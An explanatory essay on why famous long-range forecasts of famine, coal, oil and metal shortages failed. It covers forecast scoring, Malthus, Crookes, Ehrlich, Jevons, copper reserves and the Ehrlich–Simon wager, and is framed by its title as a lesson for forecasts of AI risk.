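# Why long-range forecasts of resource and technology disasters failed, and what their assumptions mean for forecasts of AI risk

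## What counts as a failed forecast?

A long-range forecast is a statement about events ten or more years ahead. For two centuries, economists, biologists, engineers and government offices have published such forecasts about food, coal, metals, oil, war and new machines. Many of the best-known ones predicted disasters that never came, and people who doubt today's warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often point to that history. How far the history supports their doubts depends on what counts as a forecast and what counts as a failure, which are both harder to define than they seem.

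### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings

The water engineer of a town that relies on a single reservoir could make four kinds of statement about its future. An unconditional forecast predicts an outcome whatever the town does in the meantime: "The reservoir will be dry by 2045." A conditional forecast claims only that the outcome will follow if certain conditions hold: "If the town keeps pumping at today's rate and rainfall does not change, the reservoir will be dry by 2045." A scenario describes one possible course of events without claiming that it is likely: "Suppose a ten-year drought, a new cannery and no pipeline; here is how the 2040s would go." A warning is meant to change what people do: "Cut pumping now, or we may run out of water."

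Suppose the town builds a pipeline in 2035, so the reservoir is full in 2045. The unconditional forecast was wrong. The conditional forecast is untested, because the town stopped pumping at the old rate. One could still test it indirectly by putting the actual pumping and rainfall into the engineer's calculations and comparing the result with the actual water level. The scenario cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can, but it fails if its events could not have happened together, or if planners who relied on it were unprepared. The warning may have been useful because it prompted the town to build the pipeline, or it may have made no difference because the town had already decided to build it.

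A conditional forecast has clearly failed if its conditions hold and its prediction is still wrong. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of old forecasts of American energy use, gives a clear example. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast energy use in 2000 on the assumption that crude oil would cost roughly $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Average prices that year were close to those figures, but the country used 103 exajoules of energy instead of the 168 they had forecast (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Since the price assumptions were about right, the error must lie in how they thought energy use responds to prices and other factors.

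It is rarely clear-cut whether a forecast failed. The political scientist William Ascher (2005) points out in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making* that many environmental forecasts assume some policy, or the lack of one, and that such conditions "rarely hold precisely". If we excused every forecast whose conditions didn't hold exactly, most of them could never be refuted, which is too generous. A forecaster who writes "if nothing changes" when something was bound to change has told readers very little, so it is fair to ask whether the condition was plausible at the time.

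Readers also ignore the conditions attached to a result. Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what would follow from given birth, death and migration rates, and "forecast" for what they expect to happen. The US Census Bureau publishes several projections at once but names a middle one as its preferred series, and most customers use it as a forecast. *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections*, a review by Bureau staff, scores the preferred series for that reason. Craig and colleagues recount that journalists similarly simplified a 1977 international energy study, reporting looming shortages but leaving out the distinction between a gap that markets could close gradually and sudden queues at the petrol pump.

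Many famous texts mix these kinds of statement. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) contains both flat predictions of famine and scenarios that he labelled as such. Some curves that look like forecasts are targets. President Nixon's "Project Independence" of 1973 came with a graph of American oil imports falling to zero by 1980. Craig and colleagues, one of whom worked in Washington at the time, call it a sketch in support of a policy goal, with little or no analysis behind it. The policy failed, since imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973, but that is not much evidence about forecasting.

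### Scoring a probability

A forecast that assigns a probability to an event is usually judged by degrees, not as simply right or wrong. One measure is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be unhelpful. If it rains one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be dry.

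The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, applies to single forecasts and to averages over many. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. Suppose that one expert gives a 90% chance of a great famine within twenty years, another gives 5%, and no famine comes:

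(0.90 − 0)² = 0.81  
(0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025

Twenty years without a famine count heavily against the 90% forecast but barely against the 5% one, because the 5% expert thought that outcome the most likely. Had the famine come, the Brier scores, where lower is better, would have been 0.01 for the 90% forecast and 0.9025 for the 5% one, so a low-probability forecast can also score badly.

Twenty years without famine are 9.5 times as probable if the true chance of famine was 5% as they are if it was 90% (0.95 against 0.10). But they are almost equally probable whether the chance was 1% or 5% (0.99 against 0.95). Even a run of quiet outcomes is only weak evidence against estimates of 5%. If fourteen independent dangers each have a 5% chance of striking, there is still about a 49% chance that none does. The absence of a catastrophe therefore does little to discredit or confirm a forecast of 5% risk.

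The squaring has a purpose. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*, the score to expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Honesty is therefore the best policy for anyone who wants a low score. An expert who believes 5% and announces 90% to get attention should expect 0.77 in place of 0.0475. People who issue warnings may reasonably care about something other than their Brier score, of course, and that is one reason to keep warnings apart from forecasts. Most of the older forecasts came with no probability at all, which is among the practical obstacles to scoring them.

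### Three assumptions

A score measures how large a forecast's error was, but not what caused it. Three assumptions recur in the long-range forecasts that went wrong.

The fixed-technology assumption is that today's methods are the only ones that will be available. On one reading, Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast is an example. Craig and colleagues cite later analysts who found that models of this type give the right energy use for 2000 only with prices several times higher than the real ones. Those analysts blamed the models' inability to represent technical change that the economy itself brings about. Ascher makes the same complaint about long-term environmental models in general, which often had no input for technical progress. He also warns against the opposite mistake of too easily invoking a new technology as the answer to a shortage, because analysts often underestimate what the new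 equipment and infrastructure will cost and how long the change will take.

The fixed-behaviour assumption is that people, firms and governments will not respond to prices, warnings or damage. Demographers in the 1930s projected low American birth rates forward almost unchanged, according to a brief on The Society Pages. They expected slow growth and an ageing population, but the baby boom followed. Energy forecasts left out people's efforts to save energy. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, households and businesses adopted more efficient equipment, and energy use stopped rising in step with the economy. Berkeley Lab, where two of the three reviewers worked, lists "Do not assume fixed laws of human behavior" among the lessons of the energy review.

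Trend extrapolation carries a past pattern forward, either by a constant amount each year (linear) or by a constant percentage (exponential). Exponential extrapolation is riskier over long periods because small differences in the rate compound. The last official US forecast before the embargo, by Dupree and West in 1972, projected that energy use would grow by 3.6% a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades. At that rate, energy use would multiply by 2.7 in 28 years. Actual growth averaged about 1.1% a year, which multiplies energy use by less than 1.4 over the same period.

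Exponential trends can also run into limits that the forecaster has not accounted for. In the 1960s, Starr noticed that the share of American energy used to generate electricity had been growing by 2.6% a year. If that trend had continued, the share would have reached 50% by 2000 and passed 100%, which is impossible, in about 2027. The actual share in 2000 was 33%.

These assumptions overlap. Extending a trend in energy use, for example, also assumes fixed behaviour, because it leaves no room for people to change their minds about insulation. The assumptions are sometimes reasonable. Census Bureau staff compared the Bureau's forecasts since 1947 with a naive rule that rates stay as they are, and the naive rule often did better. The forecasters failed to foresee turning points, above all in births and immigration. Assuming that things stay constant can't predict turning points either, so it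 works well only until one comes.

### Ascher's study, and assumption drag

In *Forecasting* (1978), the standard work on the sources of forecast error, William Ascher compared fifty years of expert forecasts with what happened and asked what the accurate ones had in common. The forecasts covered national trends in population, economics, energy, transportation and technology. His main finding was that accuracy depended more on a forecast's core assumptions than on the sophistication of its method. Core assumptions are basic beliefs about the setting, such as that families will stay small or energy will stay cheap, and even an elaborate method only works out what follows from them.

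Forecasts of American energy use in 2000 fit the finding well. The percentages below are relative to actual use, which Craig and colleagues put at 103 exajoules.

| Forecasters | Year made | Method | Forecast for 2000 (exajoules) | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute | 1963 | Economic data, technical analysis and judgement | 141 | 37% |
| Dupree and West | 1972 | Exponential trend | 201 | 95% |
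| Dupree, revised | 1975 | Earlier forecast adjusted for higher prices and new policies | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | Econometric model | 168 | 63% |

The 1979 econometric model, with its many statistically fitted relations, did about as well as an amended trend from four years earlier. The same surprise upset all four forecasts, so they are not independent tests. But other evidence also suggests that elaborate models add little to simple methods. A study of electric utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982 found that econometric techniques did not beat simple extrapolation and judgement in any sector. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at an international systems-analysis institute near Vienna, reproduced the results of the institute's multimillion-dollar energy study almost exactly, using some of its key inputs and a hand calculator.

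The rule that "assumptions matter most" is arguably close to true by definition, because almost any error can be traced to some false belief. Hudson and Jorgenson's stated price assumptions were about right, yet they still missed by 63%, so the rule holds for them only if their unstated belief in a stable economic structure counts as an assumption. It is more informative to say that a better method working from the same beliefs adds little accuracy. For a rough measurement of how much assumptions matter, Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) collected annual forecasts of German economic output along with the forecasters' published assumptions. More than 75% of the squared forecast errors moved together with squared errors in the assumptions, but setting every assumption error to zero would have cut the typical forecast error only from 1.52% to 1.13%. Assumptions therefore explain a lot of the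 error in these forecasts, though far from all of it. These are also short-range forecasts, in which the structure of the economy has less time to change.

Ascher also gave the name assumption drag to the habit of keeping core assumptions after they are out of date. When births rise for two years, a demographer cannot tell whether the rise is temporary or the start of a lasting change. Waiting will make her next forecasts badly wrong if the change lasts, and revising at once will add a new error if it doesn't. Some lag is therefore sensible, and forecasters deserve blame only when they leave a forecast unchanged after the data have settled the question. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, gives the US Department of Transportation as an example, with a graph of projections that repeated the same bias. The post criticizes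 the original mistake much less than its repetition after the data had "destroyed" it.

Dupree's 1975 revision is a milder case. He responded to the embargo within two years, but corrected less than a third of his error. Hans Landsberg, who led the 1963 study, looked back at it two decades later and concluded that "one is a captive of the time of writing or calculating". His own forecast for 1980 had been almost exactly right, but by luck, because it underestimated growth before the embargo and overestimated it afterward, and the two errors cancelled.

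### False alarms, missed harms and self-defeating forecasts

Judging a disaster forecast takes more than measuring its numerical error. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that did not occur and would not have occurred even if everyone had ignored the warning. A missed harm is a harm that occurred although forecasters had called it unlikely or had not foreseen it. A self-defeating forecast is a warning of a harm that did not occur because people acted on the warning.

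A judgment of past forecasts is distorted if it ignores harms that action prevented, how the forecasts were chosen, or harms that forecasters missed. Suppose a critic lists ten famous warnings that did not come true. If action prevented the harm in four cases, those four warnings were successes and only six were false alarms. If the critic picked the ten because they had failed, the list cannot show how often warnings fail in general. And if forecasters were judged only by their false alarms, one who never warned of anything would score best despite missing every harm that occurred.

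Forecasters can get their numbers right and still fail to foresee harm. California had repeated power cuts in 2000 and 2001, and many people blamed the state's Energy Commission for underestimating demand. Craig and colleagues report that the Commission's forecasts of peak demand were generally within 5% and, if anything, too high. Almost nobody had foreseen the combination of a dry winter that cut hydroelectric supply, growing demand in neighbouring states, many power plants out of service at once, and loopholes in new market rules that let suppliers manipulate prices.

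Forecasts described as self-defeating need the most care, because a forecaster who was simply wrong can easily claim that label. It requires evidence that people acted because of the warning and that their action prevented the harm. The early 1970s forecasts of high energy use mostly fail this test. Interviews with policymakers and analysts suggested that some energy studies influenced policy, but the oil embargo and price rises gave people enough reason to save energy even without the studies.

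A forecast can also help make itself come true. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission argued that growth in electricity demand would slow, partly because nearly every household in the Sacramento Valley already had air conditioning. The Commission was right, partly because state and then federal laws later incorporated the analysis behind its forecast and lowered demand further.

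## Why did the predicted mass famines not come?

People have predicted for more than two centuries that population would outgrow food. The English economist Thomas Malthus made the classic case in 1798. A hundred years later, the chemist William Crookes predicted when the shortage would come and proposed a remedy. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that it was too late for any remedy to prevent mass starvation.

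### Malthus's two ratios

Malthus, in *An Essay on The Principle of Population*, argued that population grows in a geometrical ratio when nothing checks it, while food grows only in an arithmetical ratio. He assumed that people need food and that the attraction between the sexes will stay as strong as it has always been. It follows that people with enough to eat will keep multiplying by a constant factor. Malthus took the factor from the United States, where the population had doubled in 25 years. He thought farmers could at best increase the harvest by a fixed amount every 25 years, equal to the original harvest.

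| Years from start | Population, if unchecked | Food | Food per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 225 | 512 | 10 | 0.02 |

Nobody can live on a fiftieth of a ration, so the last row of the table could never occur. The table shows what would happen if nothing checked population growth, and Malthus concluded that something must always check it. He summed up the possible checks as misery and vice. He thought more food would bring relief only until more children arrived and the poor were as hungry as before. He was describing a permanent pressure, and he didn't attach a date to it.

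Malthus's table used the example of a world with one billion people, which was about right for 1798, and its 225 years ended in 2023, when there were about eight billion. Food had grown at least as fast as population, and probably somewhat faster because people ate better, so his tenfold limit on food was less badly wrong than its reputation suggests. His greater mistake was to think that plentiful food would always bring more births. Misery did hold populations down for a long time, and Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) cites historians who think everyday malnutrition and disease did so more than famine. But in the twentieth century death rates fell, and then birth rates fell too, first in the countries with the most food.

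Malthus also had little reason to expect that a country could live largely on imported food. By the 1890s Britain imported three-quarters of its wheat.

### Crookes and the nitrogen shortage

William Crookes worried about that dependence in *Address of the President before the British Association*, a speech he gave in Bristol in 1898. He counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters" in the world, up from 371 million in 1871. He then went through the wheat-growing countries one by one and found room for about 100 million more acres of wheat. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, this land would feed the growing number of bread-eaters only until 1931.

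The alternative was to grow more on each acre, which requires nitrogen. Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat can only use it in compounds such as nitrates and ammonia, known as fixed nitrogen. At Rothamsted, an English research station, one field had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre a year over thirteen years without manure, and 36.4 over the next thirteen with nitrate of soda and other minerals. Crookes calculated that raising the world average to 20 bushels, enough for about thirty years' growth in demand, would take an extra 12 million tons of nitrate a year. Chile, the only large source, exported about 1.2 million. He expected its deposits to last no more than four years at the higher rate of use, even on a generous estimate of their size.

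"It is the chemist who must come to the rescue," Crookes told his audience. He suggested making nitrates by burning the nitrogen in air with an electric arc. He estimated that with cheap power from Niagara Falls, this nitrate would cost £5 a ton, compared with £7 10s for nitrate from Chile.

Chemists solved the problem, mainly by another route. In 1909 Fritz Haber made ammonia in his laboratory in Germany by combining nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had turned the reaction into an industrial process at the chemical company BASF. Crookes had predicted a shortage unless chemists found a way to fix nitrogen, and the Haber-Bosch process gave them one eighteen years before his date. His forecast was therefore never tested, so the lack of a shortage does not refute it. Other chemists had been trying to fix nitrogen for years before he spoke, so it is hard to say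 how much his speech hastened the solution.

Some of his reasoning was poor. He thought Europeans would hardly accept maize or rye in place of wheat, which he believed was uniquely suited to developing "muscle and brains". But he identified the scarce input, said what invention would relieve the shortage and estimated its cost, so a listener could revise the forecast as the chemistry advanced.

### The Population Bomb

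The first edition of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) said that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. The revised edition of 1971 extended the period to "the 1970s and 1980s". Ehrlich accepted that large programmes to grow and share food could save many lives, but he thought they would only delay the outcome without population control.

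He based his forecast on rapid population growth and lagging food production. The world had about 3.5 billion people, and at the current growth rate that number would double in about 35 years. In poor countries more than 40% of the population was under 15, so a great many people would soon become parents, whatever happened to family size. Food production in those countries had lagged behind population growth since around 1958, and the bad harvests of 1965 and 1966 had wiped out a decade of gains. He attributed much of the recovery in 1967 to good weather.

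*Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) names the physical chemist C. P. Snow and the oceanographer Roger Revelle among the older scientists who had also warned that population might overtake food. Ehrlich differed from them in his certainty. He had said that no crash programme could prevent the deaths, so he could not later explain his failed forecast by crediting such a programme.

### What happened to hunger and famine

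The world death rate is the best test of Ehrlich's forecast, because it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of starvation. It fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*.

Deaths from hunger are harder to compare. The 1971 edition predicted that at least 10 million people a year would starve in the 1970s, but it also cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million were already starving to death each year. Ehrlich pointed out that starving people usually die of disease as they weaken, so his figures appear to include deaths from chronic malnutrition, while famine statistics cover only distinct episodes. Comparing his 100 million for the decade with the famine deaths of the 1970s would therefore overstate his error.

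However, famine deaths fell steeply. In the table below, the 1970s figure comes from the economist Stephen Devereux, as reported in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. The other totals come from the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Period | Famine deaths | Average per decade |
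|---|---|---|
| 1870–1970 | about 130 million | 13 million |
| 1970s | 4–5 million | 4–5 million |
| 1970–2022 | fewer than 9 million | under 2 million |
| 1990–2022 | 3–5 million | 1–1.5 million |

These numbers are rough. De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher, who compiled the foundation's data, include only events that killed at least 100,000 people and prefer to call the result a catalogue (*Famine Datasets Methodological Annex*, 2025). They estimate that the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, around 1960, killed 36 million people, while Our World in Data (2017) used a range of 15 to 33 million. The decline doesn't depend on that one famine, because even without it the century before 1970 averaged more than nine million famine deaths a decade.

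Famines have become much less deadly but only slightly less frequent. About five began per decade before 1950 and about four afterward. They have shifted from Asia and Europe to Africa and the Middle East. Deaths have risen again lately. The World Peace Foundation finds that famines killed as many people in the last five years of its series as they did from 1990 to 2000.

Everyday hunger fell as well. About one person in four was hungry when the book appeared and about one in ten half a century later, according to United Nations figures cited by Smithsonian Magazine. Reason reports a steeper fall, from 37% of people in developing countries around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024, but the two percentages may not cover the same countries.

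### Higher yields, fewer births, more trade

Slower population growth explains almost none of the failure of Ehrlich's forecast in the years it covered. A population of 3.5 billion in 1968 that doubled every 35 years would have reached 5.4 billion in 1990, and the actual number was about 5.3 billion. The forecast failed because Ehrlich misjudged the food supply.

Most of the extra food came from higher yields. In the Green Revolution, governments and research institutes brought pesticides, machinery and high-yielding wheat and rice to poor countries. The new varieties responded well to synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, which Haber and Bosch had made possible. World cereal yields have roughly tripled since the early 1960s. Reason reports that calories per person rose by more than a third over the same period, while the population grew from 3.5 to 8.3 billion, so the total food supply has more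 than tripled. Malthus assumed that farmers could add enough food for one billion more people every 25 years. Since 1968 they have added enough for more than three billion every 25 years, at 1960s levels of consumption per person.

The new seeds were already known in 1968. William Gaud, the head of the American aid agency, coined the phrase "Green Revolution" that March, two months before Ehrlich's book came out. Ehrlich discussed the new varieties in the 1971 edition but wrote that they could buy "at the very best" a decade or two. Norman Borlaug, the wheat breeder who won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize for this work, also called the Green Revolution a temporary reprieve in his Nobel lecture, as Kovarik recounts. Nobody could have known in 1968 that yields would keep rising for half a century. To assume fixed technology was to treat that uncertainty as a firm upper limit.

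Falling birth rates mattered later. Women had about five children on average in the late 1960s, and more than half of all countries are now below the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. If the population had kept doubling every 35 years, there would be about 11 billion people today instead of 8.3 billion. The fall was much harder to foresee. Fertility had begun to drop in Taiwan and South Korea, but not in most poor countries. Ehrlich compared people who made much of falling birth rates to someone who mistakes a slightly milder December night for the approach of spring. He knew that parents in industrial countries began to want fewer children once children cost more and were less useful as farm hands. He saw "no sign" of the same change in poor countries, and he planned as if it would not happen.

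Since the nineteenth century, trade and transport had been making failed harvests less likely to cause famine. Our World in Data compares two famines in northern China that followed similar weather. The first, in the 1870s, killed 9 to 13 million people. By the time of the second, in the 1920s, transport links were much better, and half a million people died. Crookes had thought it "almost certain" that the United States would be importing wheat within a generation. Ehrlich reported that in 1966 the country shipped nine million tons to India, a quarter of its crop, but he expected the shipments to dwindle because American surpluses had run out.

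Researchers disagree about how much the extra food contributed to the fall in famine deaths. De Waal and colleagues conclude from their catalogue that population growth does not generate famine, that most famines since 1870 have accompanied war, and that growing more food is not the way to prevent them. Some famines have struck without a general food shortage. In Bangladesh in 1974, food prices soared although the food available per person had not dropped significantly, apparently because floods led traders and households to expect a shortage. Government relief can also prevent deaths when harvests fail. During the drought of 1972–73 in the Indian state of Maharashtra, public works employed up to five million people. The economist Jean Drèze judged that these works averted a famine, although the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated 130,000 excess deaths.

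Such evidence explains the famines that happened but omits those that higher yields prevented. The harvests of 1968 could not have fed eight billion people, even in a peaceful and well-governed world. Ehrlich calculated that the food available at the time, if shared equally, would have provided barely enough calories for everyone then alive. Higher yields probably account for most of the fall in everyday hunger, while peace, transport and relief account for more of the fall in famine deaths.

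### Ehrlich's defence and the obituaries

Ehrlich never accepted that the book had failed. He told Smithsonian Magazine that critics kept quoting his scenarios as predictions. That complaint is fair for the passages he had labelled as scenarios, but the sentence about hundreds of millions of deaths was not one of them. He also pointed to the famines that struck India, Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa in the 1970s, but war caused most of the famine deaths of that decade.

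*The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009), which Paul Ehrlich wrote with his wife Anne, argues that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* had become even more important in the forty years since it was published. That same year he called the book "way too optimistic" because of problems such as climate change and toxic pollution. Those dangers are real, but they are different from the famine he had forecast, and he gave no date by which anyone could check the new warning. He still described the decline in hunger as a reprieve and thought a rise in the death rate was the most likely outcome. William Ascher's term "assumption drag" seems to fit. Ehrlich had reason to doubt the Green Revolution in 1971, when it had produced only a few harvests, but much less reason after forty years of rising yields.

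Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026. Three obituaries judged him differently, but none claimed that the predicted famines came. Reason called him a false prophet and cited the bet on metal prices that he lost in 1990. Kovarik considered the warnings overstated but plausible for their time, and credited the Green Revolution with averting the disaster. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), colleagues remembered him as a founder of the study of co-evolution who had the courage to challenge accepted doctrines.

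### Coercive population policies

Fear of overpopulation also caused harm. Smithsonian Magazine describes programmes in Egypt, Tunisia, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan that paid health workers by the number of contraceptive coils they inserted. In many Indian states, people had to undergo sterilization to obtain water, electricity, ration cards or medical care, and the magazine reports more than eight million sterilizations in 1975 alone. It also reports that China's one-child policy led to possibly 100 million coerced abortions.

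It is uncertain how much the book contributed to this. The magazine holds that Ehrlich's statements added to the alarm behind such programmes, which the World Bank, the International Planned Parenthood Federation and other bodies promoted and funded. But that alarm predated the book. India had run an official family-planning programme since 1952, and William Vogt's best-selling *Road to Survival* had made a similar case in 1948. Ehrlich's book sold poorly until he appeared on American television in 1970, and the magazine offers no evidence that Indian or Chinese officials acted because of it. The book probably made drastic measures easier to defend, especially among Western donors, but that is far from showing that the programmes depended on it.

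Ehrlich's book called for population control in the United States "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and he wanted the US government to press other governments to run vasectomy campaigns. He did not advocate the brutality that followed or consider himself responsible for it.

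## Why have metals and oil not run out on schedule?

The world now mines far more copper and pumps far more oil than it did when the best-known warnings of shortage appeared. Forecasts of mineral shortage still seem safer than forecasts of famine, because coal, copper and oil took millions of years to form and can't be replaced each year like a harvest.

### Jevons and British coal

In the 1860s Britain used more coal than all other countries combined, and its factories, railways and ships increasingly ran on steam. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long Britain's coal use could keep growing. He had ten years of reliable figures, which showed growth of about 3.5% a year. At that rate, consumption would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million in 1961. Britain would burn about 100 billion tons in 110 years, more than the 83 billion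 tons that the geologist Edward Hull had estimated lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. The deepest mine at the time went down about 2,500 feet.

Jevons concluded that growth had to stop, not that the mines would be empty by 1970. He called the mines "literally inexhaustible", because coal would become too expensive to dig long before anyone reached the last of it. He expected the check on growth to become noticeable within a century, and thought that "perhaps within a lifetime" fuel would be expensive enough to damage British industry. The caption of his graph, which The Victorian Web reproduces, describes the rising curve as "showing the impossibility of a long continuance of that progress". Two royal commissions nevertheless treated the curve as a prediction and dismissed his argument when consumption fell below it.

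The book is weaker where Jevons rules out remedies. He calculated that the Dowlais ironworks would need 1,000 large windmills, which would stand idle in calm weather. Water power depended on the right site and on rain. He correctly pointed out that electricity distributes power but is not a source of it. He also denied that more efficient engines would save coal. If an engine does the same work with half the coal, its owner can afford to run it more, and total coal use rises if the demand for work more than doubles. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox. He thought importing coal was a "commercial impossibility" because moving the factories to the foreign coalfields would be cheaper than shipping such a bulky fuel to Britain.

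British coal output peaked at about 290 million tons in 1913, when Jevons's curve would have reached 500 million. By 1961 it had fallen to about 190 million. Jevons was right that growth could not continue and that other countries would overtake Britain, as the United States did around 1900. But he expected prosperity to stop growing when coal output did. Britain instead turned to oil, gas, nuclear power and eventually wind, and became many times richer. By the early 2000s it was importing more coal than it mined.

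His objection to wind was reasonable for the windmills he knew, which had the power of seven horses at most. One large offshore turbine now has more capacity than all the engines at Dowlais had. His mistake was to assume that what was true of the machines of 1865 would stay true for the next hundred years.

### Reserves and resources

Reserves are the part of a mineral deposit that is known and profitable to extract at present prices with present methods. Resources are the larger total, which also includes known deposits that are too poor or too deep to mine profitably, and deposits that geologists think exist but nobody has found. In *Copper*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), Flanagan (2026) puts world copper reserves at 980 million tons. In its latest assessment of copper resources, for 2015, the agency counted 1.5 billion tons in identified deposits and estimated another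 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones.

Suppose a company owns 10 million tons of copper in rich ore that costs $6,000 a ton to extract, and 30 million tons in poorer ore that costs $9,000. If copper sells for $8,000 a ton, the company's reserves are 10 million tons. If the price rises to $10,000, they become 40 million, although nobody has discovered more copper. With copper still at $8,000, a new process that cut the cost of extracting copper from the poorer ore to $7,000 a ton would also raise reserves to 40 million. Reserves can also shrink when prices fall.

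Exploration adds to reserves too, but it costs money, and a company gains little from proving that ore exists if it will not sell that ore for fifty years. Companies therefore tend to stop exploring once they have found enough for the next few decades. A figure of thirty or forty years' supply may reflect how far ahead companies plan more than how much metal exists. The same distinction matters for estimates of the data and electricity available to AI developers.

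Even the definition of "known and profitable" leaves room for judgement. Flanagan lists 100 million tons of reserves for Australia, but only 27 million meet the country's reporting code for mining companies or an equivalent standard.

### How long does a reserve last?

If a country has a reserve *R* and uses an amount *C* each year, the reserve will last *R*/*C* years. That holds only if use stays constant. If use grows at a rate *r*, then in *t* years it will be *C*e^(*rt*), and the total used over *T* years will be

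*C*(e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*.

The reserve runs out when this total equals *R*. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = ln(*r* × *R*/*C* + 1)/*r*.

Growth in consumption greatly shortens the time a stock lasts. Hull's 83 billion tons of coal would have lasted almost 1,000 years at the 1861 rate of use, but only about 100 if use grew by 3.5% a year. With that growth, half as much coal again would have lasted only about eleven years longer. Jevons understood this and told readers not to worry much about the exact size of the stock.

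*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows and colleagues, applied the formula to nineteen minerals and fuels. For copper, the authors took known reserves of 308 million tons, enough for 36 years at constant use, and growth in use of 4.6% a year:

ln(0.046 × 36 + 1)/0.046 = ln(2.656)/0.046 ≈ 21 years.

They also worked out what would happen if reserves were five times as large:

ln(0.046 × 180 + 1)/0.046 = ln(9.28)/0.046 ≈ 48 years.

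Counting from 1970, those periods ended in about 1991 and 2018. Critics have often read such figures as predicted dates of exhaustion, especially the 31 years that the table gives for oil at constant use. *The Limits to Growth* used the table to illustrate how growth shortens the life of a fixed stock. It said that actual availability would depend on ore grades, mining costs, new technology, substitution and how consumers responded to prices. For chromium, its formula gave 95 years, but a more detailed calculation that allowed for those factors gave 125. The book's main argument was based on a computer model called World3, not on this table.

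According to Flanagan's summary, miners had extracted about 600 million tons of copper by 2015. They have extracted roughly 200 million more since. Counting backward from 1970 at the table's growth rate suggests that they mined less than 200 million tons before then. They have therefore mined about 600 million tons since 1970, twice that year's reserves, and the remaining reserves are three times as large as they were in 1970.

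| | 1970 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known reserves | 308 million tons | 980 million tons |
| Annual use (1970) or mine output (2025) | about 8.6 million tons | 23 million tons |
| Years of supply at a constant rate | 36 | 43 |

Copper use also grew more slowly than the table assumed, at about 2% a year instead of 4.6%. At the higher rate, the world would now be using about 100 million tons a year. Growth was slower partly because aluminium has replaced copper in many power cables, as have optical fibre in telephone lines and plastic in water pipes. But slower growth alone doesn't explain why copper hasn't run out, because at 2% growth the 1970 reserves would have lasted 27 years instead of 21. Copper has lasted longer than that mostly because of the new reserves.

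Copper is still finite. If miners could extract all five billion tons of the resources estimated for 2015, and output grew 2% a year from today's level, the copper would run out in about 84 years. That figure has the same weakness as the old one, because it assumes that use will keep growing at a fixed rate whatever the price, and that geologists have correctly guessed how much is left to find.

### The Ehrlich–Simon wager

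The American economist Julian Simon thought that people who forecast shortages should be willing to bet on prices. As Donella Meadows later described his offer, the other side could choose any resource and any future date. Simon would pay if the price had risen by then and collect if it had fallen. Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren accepted in 1980, choosing chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years.

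On paper, Ehrlich's side bought $200 worth of each metal. In 1990 the two sides would price the same quantities again, adjust for inflation, and settle the difference in cash. Simon accepted that a shortage would raise the price for a time. But a higher price encourages miners to look for more ore, manufacturers to use less metal, and inventors to find substitutes. He expected those responses to leave the metal cheaper than before the shortage. Ehrlich expected growing demand to outpace them, although he said he would have preferred to bet on some measure of the environment, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Stanford Professor known for the book 'The Population Bomb' dead at 93*.

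Adjusted for inflation, the prices of all five metals fell. The $1,000 basket was worth about $424, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The reserve lifetimes from 1972 would have been a poor guide to the result. In the table, chromium had 95 years left and tin only 15 if use kept growing, but both became cheaper.

In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) tested how the bet would have gone at other times. Using inflation-adjusted prices for the same five metals from 1900 to 2008, they started a new bet in every year for which they had enough data. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8%, and 59.5% of the 84 bets lasting 25 years. The decade that began in 1980 was one of his fifteen worst, and the one from 1998 to 2008 was his best.

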